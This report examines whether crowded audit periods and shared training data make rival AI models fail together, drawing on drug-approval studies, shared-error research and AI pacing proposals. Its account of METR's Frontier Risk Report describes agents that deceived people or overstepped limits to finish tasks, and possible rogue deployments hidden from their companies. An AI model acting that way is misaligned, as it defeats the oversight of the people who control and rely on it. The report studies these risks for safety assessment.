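If the result is right, auditors seem to have used the quieter period to do the same work more cheaply. AI evaluators might do the same, since they could use the time freed by spacing out audits either to test more thoroughly or to cut staff. Given the three studies, crowding probably makes some audits a little worse, but there is no good estimate of how much.

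### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limits for reviewing new drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let it collect fees from drug companies in return for reviewing the most important ("priority") drugs within six months and the rest within twelve, a limit that fell to ten months after 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing the fees.

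*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that the deadlines changed when the FDA decided. For priority drugs not yet approved, the estimated chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month of review as in the fourth, and it dropped sharply after the deadline. Before the law, there was no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth under the second. That shift is hard to explain unless the deadlines caused the peak.

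Whether the rush made drugs less safe is much more controversial. In the first comparison, *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

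The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed black box warnings for 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, but with counts this small, a few missing warnings can change the result substantially.

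The 2012 study extended the work to 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that review suffered most in its last stages, when officials settle the label warnings and the plans for managing a drug's risks.

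Other researchers dispute this. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 study, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and also found no link between when in the review period a drug was approved and later safety problems. In their data, 30 drugs received new boxed warnings and 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

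The 2017 study also suggests how a misleading link between deadlines and safety problems could arise. Drugs that already carried a boxed warning when the FDA approved them were 3.88 times as likely to get another one later. If reviewers argue for longer over dangerous drugs, those drugs will tend to reach the deadline and cause more safety problems afterwards, even if nobody rushed. Clark Nardinelli, who worked on both critical studies, was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the outcome. Their objections therefore call for some caution, but they aren't necessarily wrong. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions, but no strong evidence that they make drugs less safe.

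Even if Carpenter is right, his studies support only part of the case against common schedules. The FDA's clock starts when a company submits its drug, so each deadline is set independently and two drugs usually have different ones. The studies measure the pressure a deadline puts on a single review, which is also what AI evaluators complained about in 2026.

### Drugs approved in December

Drug approvals offer a better parallel for bunching. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.64% of all their drugs in December, more than double the average for other months. No formal rule explains this. The FDA's reporting year, for instance, ends in September. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and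 before Lunar New Year in Asia, so regulators seem to be trying to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved in other months, after the researchers adjusted for the disease and the year of approval. The estimates for the United States and Europe were similar, though the American one was only marginally significant. Drugs approved in the last ten days of a month showed a comparable increase.

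When December's share of the year's American approvals rose by nine percentage points, a typical amount of variation, each drug approved that month had about 10% more reported adverse effects. Europe showed an effect of similar size. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that a crowded period makes things worse for everything in it.

Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

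- Regulators might save difficult drugs for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in what they targeted in the body.
- Companies might submit dangerous drugs at a time that would bring them up for review in December. But drugs whose submission dates implied a December decision had no more adverse effects than others.
- December drugs might simply have more users, and so more reports. But the result survived when the researchers allowed for the size of the American market.

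These checks make the finding more believable than a simple comparison of months, but regulators still didn't assign drugs to December at random. The study also can't distinguish the effect of a heavy workload from the effect of wanting to improve the year's figures. A regulator that has approved few drugs by November may feel pressure to approve more, even if its staff have time to review them properly. AI evaluators have no annual approval figures to improve, and most don't approve models. They report what they find, and the developer decides whether to launch.

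A higher rate of side effects also does not prove that faster approval did more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues note that if regulators are usually too cautious, patients may gain from getting a drug sooner. But they saw little sense in regulators being less cautious only in December. They suggested limiting any month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months, or reviewing drugs from busy periods a second time before they go on sale.

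### From worse tests to correlated failures

If crowding makes AI evaluations worse, more models will fail and more pairs of models will fail together, but their failures may still be independent. Suppose worse evaluations raise each model's chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.15. If failures are independent, the chance that two models both fail rises from 0.0025 to 0.0225. Joint failures become nine times as likely, but the correlation is still zero because one model's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing.

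Correlation appears when the quality of testing varies from one period to another and the same period affects both models. Let p be the chance that a model fails, and let it take a different value in each period. Within any one period, the two models fail independently. Across all periods,

P(both fail) = (average p)² + variance of p.

The first term is the probability that both models would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance, is added because some periods are worse than others. If one model failed, the period is more likely to have been a bad one, so the other model is more likely to have failed too. Dividing the variance by (average p) × (1 − average p) gives the correlation φ.

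To illustrate, we can pretend that the corrected drug figures of 5% and 15% apply to quiet and crowded periods of AI testing, respectively.

| Testing conditions | Average chance that a model fails | Chance that both fail | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quiet | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Always crowded | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Always in between | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Half quiet, half crowded, same for both models | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |

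Even a threefold difference in failure rates between quiet and crowded periods produces a correlation of only 0.03. With a 20% difference, like the one for drugs approved in December, joint failures would be less than 1% more common than if failures were independent. A correlation of 0.5 would require a far more extreme difference, such as models never failing after most periods but failing 55% of the time after the worst two in every eleven.

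A small correlation matters more when there are more models. With ten models that each fail independently 10% of the time, the chance that four or more fail is 1.3%. If half the periods are quiet and half are crowded, as in the bottom row of the table, that chance nearly doubles to 2.5%, even though the average number of failures stays the same.

The calculation also assumes that a faulty model fails in the period when it was released. But a fault can stay latent for months before something triggers it. Releasing two models in the same busy week could therefore correlate their faults without making them fail at the same time, unless something triggers both faults at once, such as a single attack that works on both models.

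A hurried evaluator could do more damage by skipping the same test for every model. Suppose two models have the same fault, and a particular test would catch it 90% of the time in each, independently. The fault then goes undetected in both only 1% of the time. If the evaluator skips that test because it has too many models to examine, the fault goes undetected in both every time. The evaluator is probably most likely to skip whichever test comes last, such as the check of final safeguards that AISI could not complete for GPT-5.5. Skipping tests this way could produce a large correlation, but only if rival developers' models have the same faults.

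## The case that shared data and methods matter more than dates

Hurried testing can let the same fault through in several models only if the models already have it. Those who think shared data and methods matter most see those underlying faults as the main problem. Rival developers train on similar text with similar methods, so their models have many of the same faults, whether they launch on the same day or three months apart.

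Suppose two developers both train on a popular web page that gives the wrong maximum dose of a drug. If one of them delays its launch by a month, both models still learn the wrong dose. If each model stays in service for a year, the delay only cuts the time both are in use from twelve months to eleven. Their replacements may also train on the page, and the error would then persist after the original models are retired.

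The argument is weaker for faults that a later developer can fix before launch, such as a published jailbreak. A false claim repeated across the training data is harder to notice, and correcting it may mean retraining the model. How much dates matter depends partly on which kind of fault is more common, and there doesn't seem to be a count of either.

### How models come to share faults

Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, so a myth repeated on thousands of pages reaches all of them. Gaps in the data can do as much damage as myths. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, work out the effect of a gap in an idealised case, where several models decide whether applicants are qualified. Suppose a certain kind of qualified applicant makes up a fraction p of the population, and all the models learn from the same N examples. The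 chance that the examples include nobody of that kind is

(1 − p)^N.

When this happens, the models have no evidence that such people are qualified, and all of them may turn the same person away.

If p is one in a thousand and N is 1,000, the chance of a gap is about 37%. Five developers who share one dataset would all have the gap 37% of the time. If each developer had collected its own 1,000 examples, all five would have it only 0.7% of the time. A single shared dataset of 5,000 examples would also reduce the chance to 0.7%, because the chance depends on the total number of independent examples.

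The same work separates errors caused by the data from errors caused by random choices in training. Retraining on the same data can remove the second kind, but it can't supply a missing example. Delaying the launch removes neither kind, because the developer doesn't retrain the model. The formula gives no estimate for real language models, which learn from vastly more text and do much more than sort applicants, but some subjects will be rare in any collection of text.

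Similar training methods may add to the problem. Developers first train a "base" language model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of several models, using a similarity score (explained below) on which unrelated models get 0 and identical ones can get 1. The base version of Falcon3 7B scored 0.04 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with Mistral 7B. For the tuned versions, the scores were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues think the developers may have tuned their models on similar sets of instructions.

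They also suspected that changing a model's architecture would not make it much less similar to others, but their results were mixed. They tested a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Its base version resembled the Falcon transformer more than it resembled Llama or Mistral, which suggests that a shared developer matters more than a shared architecture. But after tuning, the Mamba model's similarity scores were only 0.07 with Llama and 0.06 with Mistral, less than half the Falcon transformer's. With so few models, either pattern could be due to chance.

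Distillation is a more direct way to pass on a fault. It works like this:

1. A developer puts a large number of questions to an existing model, the "teacher".
2. The developer trains another model, the "student", to reproduce the answers.
3. The student learns some of the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge.
4. If a second developer uses the same teacher, the two students share those mistakes, even though their developers never exchanged anything.

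An experiment by Goel and colleagues gives an idea of how often mistakes carry over at step 3. In 180 training runs, they trained larger models (the students) on yes-or-no answers from smaller models (the teachers). They then looked at new questions that the student could answer correctly when trained on the true answers instead. The student missed about 3% of these questions when its teacher was right and 28% when its teacher was wrong. Some of that gap probably arises because small models fail on harder questions, but we would also expect a gap if students copy their teachers' mistakes.

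Models distilled from the same teacher may also share security weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, estimated how many different attacks it would take to break a given share of a group of models. Fewer attacks were needed to break groups distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from a Claude model than to break the groups they came from. In a smaller experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits, distillation made the group easier to break but barely changed how easy each program was to break on its own, so testing the programs one at a time would have missed the change.

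The models in each of these groups learned from a common teacher, so the result applies to rival frontier developers only if they train on one another's outputs or on those of the same third model. This could happen by accident, because people post model-written text on the web, where any developer may collect it. Developers might not notice the problem by reading the text, because distillation can pass on traits that are invisible in the training data (Cloud and colleagues, 2025, cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues). It is less clear how much such traits transfer between models built on different base models.

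### Three ways to measure shared errors

Suppose two models answer the same ten four-option questions, and each gets six right. Their errors can overlap a lot, as in Pair X below, or hardly at all, as in Pair Y.

| | Pair X | Pair Y |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | 3 |
| Only one right | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 2 | 1 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | 0 |
| Error agreement | 0.67 | 1.00 |
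| Chance-adjusted similarity (κp) | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Correlated wrong-answer agreement | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Kim and colleagues measure error agreement, which is the share of questions missed by both models on which they chose the same wrong answer. Pair X agreed on two out of three such questions, and Pair Y on one out of one. Models that chose among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time.

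The chance-adjusted similarity κp, from Goel and colleagues, counts agreement on right answers as well, and then subtracts what two independent models with the same accuracy would produce:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 60% of the time are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the questions. They are both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore 0.36 + 0.053 = 0.413. Pair X agreed on seven questions out of ten, so its κp is (0.7 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) = 0.49. Pair Y agreed on four, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

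The full version of κp uses the probability a model gives to each option, not only its top choice. If one model puts 51% on A and 49% on B, and another does the reverse, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are almost the same. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the results gives an observed agreement of about 0.5 on that question, which is fairer than the 0 from comparing top choices.

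*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* measures correlated wrong-answer agreement by dividing the number of matching wrong answers by the number of cases where at least one model erred. This gives two out of five for Pair X and one out of seven for Pair Y. The study also corrects for chance agreement, because some wrong options tempt nearly everyone. Suppose any two other models that both miss a question choose the same wrong option half the time. Chance would then give 0.125, and the corrected scores would be 0.31 for Pair X and 0.02 for Pair Y.

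Pair Y is more similar by error agreement but much less similar by the other two measures. It is clearly the better choice for someone who wants a backup model, because when one of its models fails, the other is usually right. Error agreement covers only the cases where both models are wrong, and measures whether they give the same wrong answer or different ones that would reveal the mistake.

### Which models err alike

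In the largest dataset that Kim and colleagues used, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The 60% figure cited at the start comes from a second leaderboard, where 71 models answered questions with four options and the random rate would be 33%.

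The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic of a pair of models is associated with higher error agreement when the other characteristics are held constant. The last row of the table is the sum of three of these estimates, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two accuracies in combination.

| Characteristic of the pair | Change in error agreement, 349 models | Change in error agreement, 71 models |
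|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

In the larger dataset, models of similar size also had more errors in common. The smaller dataset is closer to the frontier because it includes proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In that dataset, high accuracy was associated with about six times as much extra agreement as a shared developer was, though the ratio depends on how large an increase in accuracy is used for the comparison.

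Rival companies' best models tend to make the same mistakes, as we would expect if the companies use much the same data and methods. Another possible explanation is that the questions strong models still get wrong are the ones with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may choose those more often.

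One pair that stands out is Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. If there is a private one, company names can be a poor guide to what models have in common.

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with capability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had higher κp on both sets of questions.

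Similar errors also affect grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An evaluator who relied on such a judge could miss shared faults whether the models were released together or a year apart.

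Even ordinary writing contains clues about which models will fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* (2026) uses 38 models, which each answered 100 open-ended prompts about 50 times. It measures their likeness with a compression program, which shrinks text by finding repeated patterns. If two answers share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With C for compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is

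(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they take 200 bytes together, the distance is 100/120, or 0.83. If they take only 140, it is 0.33. The study then removes the part of the distance that comes only from using the same characters equally often, which it estimates by scrambling the answers and measuring the distance again.

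Pairs of AI systems whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated groups of tests. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative in all ten groups. Corrected wrong-answer agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. The link is modest, explaining only about 5% of the variation left after those adjustments. With accuracy held fixed, similarity of meaning alone had no clear link with shared errors.

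This study is some of the better evidence that models fail alike because of how they are built. The writing samples were unrelated to the tests, so whatever connects the two must be a fairly general feature of the models. It could come from training data, tuning, or the settings the models ran under, and the study doesn't separate these.

### Three models forecasting the same events

The correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks even stronger because the three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) come from different companies. Each model estimated the chance of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The study then correlated the models' errors, calculated as the forecast minus 1 if the event happened and minus 0 if it didn't. Correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably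 seen in training made almost no difference.

However, much of this correlation could come from how errors are defined. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people who know nothing about them make unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the models' errors.

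The study contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That comparison is fair only if the human figures also come from yes-or-no questions and the same kind of subtraction. Comparing the models with individual people on these 568 questions would be better. The models' shared bias is stronger evidence, since all three overestimated the chance that events would happen by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. But three models with unrelated biases would all err in the same direction a quarter of the time.

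The second part of the study tests whether human forecasters have picked up the models' errors. It follows 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models later predicted (a correlation of 0.20). They also moved towards what happened, and once the study controls for that, the models' apparent influence is too small to distinguish from zero.

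The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. As a group, they were much more accurate than any of the three models and had little reason to copy the models. People who know less about a subject might rely on a model more.

The third part suggests that people influenced the models, rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT's launch, the crowd overestimated and underestimated in roughly the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, which would fit the idea that shared text produces shared errors. But after the launch the correlation was −0.28, and neither number is reliable because each is based on only five subject areas.

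### Hard questions and favourite letters

Models with no common fault can still err together because some questions are harder than others. If two models each miss 5% of the easy half of a test and 45% of the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half, we would expect both to be wrong on 10.25% of the questions, rather than the 6.25% implied by their overall error rate of 25%. The same arithmetic applies to quiet and crowded periods of testing.

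Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) When they accounted for difficulty, the extra correlation between models shrank greatly and became slightly negative for some pairs.

This might mean that the models share few faults, but Jo and colleagues had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' answers. If every model has learned the same myth, every model will miss the question about it, and the method will treat the question as hard instead of detecting a shared fault. Jo and colleagues showed this problem by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The correlation between those models almost disappeared, although they probably have much in common, and it returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently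 flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right for the leaderboard with the proprietary models. Giving the same questions to people would help, because a question that most people find easy and most models miss is probably not hard in itself.

Jo and colleagues' result seems to conflict with a check by Goel and colleagues, who grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they took this to mean that difficulty didn't explain the trend. Jo and colleagues estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option, so their method also removes agreement that arises because one wrong option misleads most models. Goel and colleagues' method leaves that agreement in. This difference probably accounts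 for part of the conflict, but it doesn't explain why the option is misleading. It could be a trick by the test writer, or an error that all the models picked up from the same web pages.

Question difficulty may explain the overall agreement in models' errors. It is a weaker explanation of why some pairs agree more than others, since all the pairs in a dataset face the same questions. Difficulty therefore doesn't easily account for the findings that models err more alike when they come from the same company or write similarly.

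Models' test-taking habits can also be mistaken for shared gaps in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 four-option questions, reordering the options so that each correct answer appeared once under every letter. If models lack the same piece of knowledge, their answers to the questions that depend on it should be right or wrong together. Apart from overall ability, the largest such pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the question's subject.

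Much of that pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the correct answer placed under each of the four letters in turn. Very little structure remained, and what remained depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

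The way a tester runs a model can also create a false pattern. In 12 runs where Ali drew each of a model's answers separately, there was no group of questions that the model tended to get right or wrong together. Such groups appeared in all three runs where the questions shared a random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

Ali looked for groups of questions, while Kim and colleagues counted how often two models give the same wrong answer, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a preference for certain answer letters could inflate Kim and colleagues' measure too. Two models that choose "A" whenever they are unsure will agree on every question that both guess wrong, even if they share no other fault. Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct, so this may matter less for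 frontier models.

### What the studies leave open about dates

None of these studies appears to use release dates or training-data cut-offs to explain why two models err alike, so the claim that dates matter little is untested. There is reasonably good evidence that models share errors, and that they share more when they have certain ingredients in common, though the size of the effect is in doubt. But dates could still matter even if shared ingredients matter a great deal.

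Kim and colleagues come closest to including dates. Their regression on 349 models has a variable called "generation", which probably refers to a model's version within its family. Later generations had higher error agreement, by about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation. In a smaller dataset, where 20 models scored how well CVs matched jobs, whether a model was its company's latest made no detectable difference. Both variables describe one model at a time, so they don't show whether two models came out close together.

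The study also simulated a job market in which every firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm used the latest model from some company, slightly more applicants got no interview anywhere than when firms chose models at random. The increase was much larger when all the firms used the same model. But the latest models did not all date from the same time, as the version names of two of them give dates of July and October 2024. They were also the most accurate models, and more accurate models tend to share more errors anyway.

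Even a study that included dates could attribute to timing an effect of shared data. Two models launched in the same month have probably learned from web pages collected up to about the same time, and perhaps from the outputs of the same older models. Suppose error agreement depends only on how much training data two models share, and equals 0.3 plus 0.4 times the overlap. Suppose also that models launched in the same month share 90% of their data, and so agree on 66% of their joint errors, while models launched a year apart share 60% and agree on 54%. Comparing the two groups would show that models launched together make more similar errors. But if a developer held back one of two models due to launch in the same month for a year, the pair would still agree on 66% of their joint errors, because the delay would not change how much data they share.

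Researchers and anyone writing a rule about schedules would need to separate the effects of dates from those of shared data and methods. Delaying the launch of a finished model doesn't change the data or methods used to build it. Making developers start training at different times might, because the later developer would have newer text and a different choice of teacher models. It would also have its rival's finished model to learn from, which could make the two models more alike.

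## The case that common dates and common tests lower the risk

If rival models have the same faults whenever they launch, spacing out the launches does little to remove those faults and may make it harder to recognise that they are shared. An evaluator that examines one model in March and another in September could mistake one shared fault for two unrelated problems. Supporters of common dates and tests argue that giving every model the same test in the same period makes the results comparable, reveals shared faults, and lets developers fix them together. They also argue that waiting for the results puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals wait too.

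These arguments support common tests and shared information more directly than common release dates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to follow a standardised process and produce reports with a standard structure. But they would combine periodic checks with continuous monitoring and with reviews after a new release or a serious incident, so many reviews would follow each developer's own schedule. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues for joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, all of which are possible even if developers launch months apart.

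### Testing models side by side

Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. That makes the results hard to compare, since a model may look safer than its rival only because its developer gave the evaluator less time.

Side-by-side tests are also rare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and only three cover models from two developers.

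Testing at the same time matters more for companies than for models. An evaluator can run a new test on an old model years later if the developer kept a copy, but can't go back and inspect how a company supervised its AI agents at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer that takes the same test six months after its rivals may also have found out what is in it and trained its model to pass.

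Comparing models can also help identify a cause. If one company's model cheats on difficult programming tasks, the reason could be a quirk of that company's training. If four companies' models cheat in the same way, the cause is more likely to be methods the companies share, though a badly designed test could also produce the pattern.

Once an evaluator has found a shared fault, developers may do better to fix it at the same time. If a jailbreak works on several models and one developer announces a repair, attackers learn what to try on the others. The evaluator could instead tell every developer privately and set a common deadline for repairs. No one seems to have measured how much this would help. If every developer applied the same repair, any mistake in it would become a new common fault.

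### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot published on 19 May 2026, is the closest thing to a joint assessment so far. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March 2026. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it aimed to regularly assess whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

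According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also collected incidents the companies reported privately.

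The main danger METR considered was a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made it a priority to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

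METR also found that, on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality and were not foolproof.

All these findings describe the companies as a group. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. The public therefore learned that the problem affected more than one company, but not whether one company's agents misbehaved more than another's. If one developer had found a training method that reduced deception, a public ranking of the companies might have drawn attention to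 it. METR could still have pointed out such differences privately.

METR also did some work outside the common tests. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring, which gave METR more direct evidence about Anthropic than about the other companies.

METR thought the pilot was broad and deep enough to limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. For risks from misaligned AI, it also considered periodic assessments of companies much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. This is some of the best support for a common audit window, but METR's window wasn't tied to launch dates.

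Rivalry may make such comparisons harder to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered one developer, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### The cost of waiting alone

A developer that waits for tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two developers finish similar models at the same time, and each can either launch now or spend another month on tests. The models will bring in $100 million in total, which the developers split evenly if they launch together. If one launches first, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million. A developer that skips the tests expects to lose $20 million because of faults the tests would have found. One that waits loses $5 million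 from the delay.

| Profit in $ million (A, B) | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| A launches now | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

A earns $15 million more by launching now, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore launch and earn $30 million each, although each would have earned $45 million if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that term to the real companies that July.

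A fine of more than $15 million for skipping the tests would make waiting the better choice, provided the regulator caught every offender. With a fine of $40 million, the regulator would need to catch more than 37.5% of them.

Customers might partly replace the regulator by avoiding developers that skip tests. Suppose a developer that skips tests its rival has run loses another $20 million because customers distrust it. Launching while the rival waits then earns it $40 million, less than the $45 million it would earn if both waited. Each developer will therefore wait if it expects the other to wait, but will still launch if it expects the other to launch.

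Lawfare quotes a leading developer that took roughly this position, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But a developer in the original game could also profit by making that promise and breaking it, so the statement isn't enough to tell which game the companies are playing.

Neither version needs a common launch date. The two developers in the example launch together only because they finished together. If one had finished three months earlier, a rule requiring a month of tests for every model would delay each launch by a month, and the launches would still be three months apart.

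### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed a way for developers to slow down together. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents might repeat the attack on Hugging Face with far worse results. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
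2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the game's terms, he wanted to move the companies from $30 million each to $45 million each, while the evaluators caught anyone who cheated.

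Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to let in evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI had become the second company to commit to the first step, letting in evaluators, but the leaders had agreed on pace only in general terms.

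Even that led to a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had unlawfully coordinated to slow AI development. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) explains that the four users who sued treated Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance.

The law firm Vinson & Elkins, which Legal 500 cites, considers joint safety tests and sharing information about threats lawful. It thinks an agreement to slow down is much harder to defend, because competition law is especially strict about rivals agreeing to produce less. If that is right, developers can compare models and coordinate repairs fairly safely, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree to wait. Felstead warned in 2025 that fear of antitrust action could deter even useful cooperation.

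On 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that his ideas included a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

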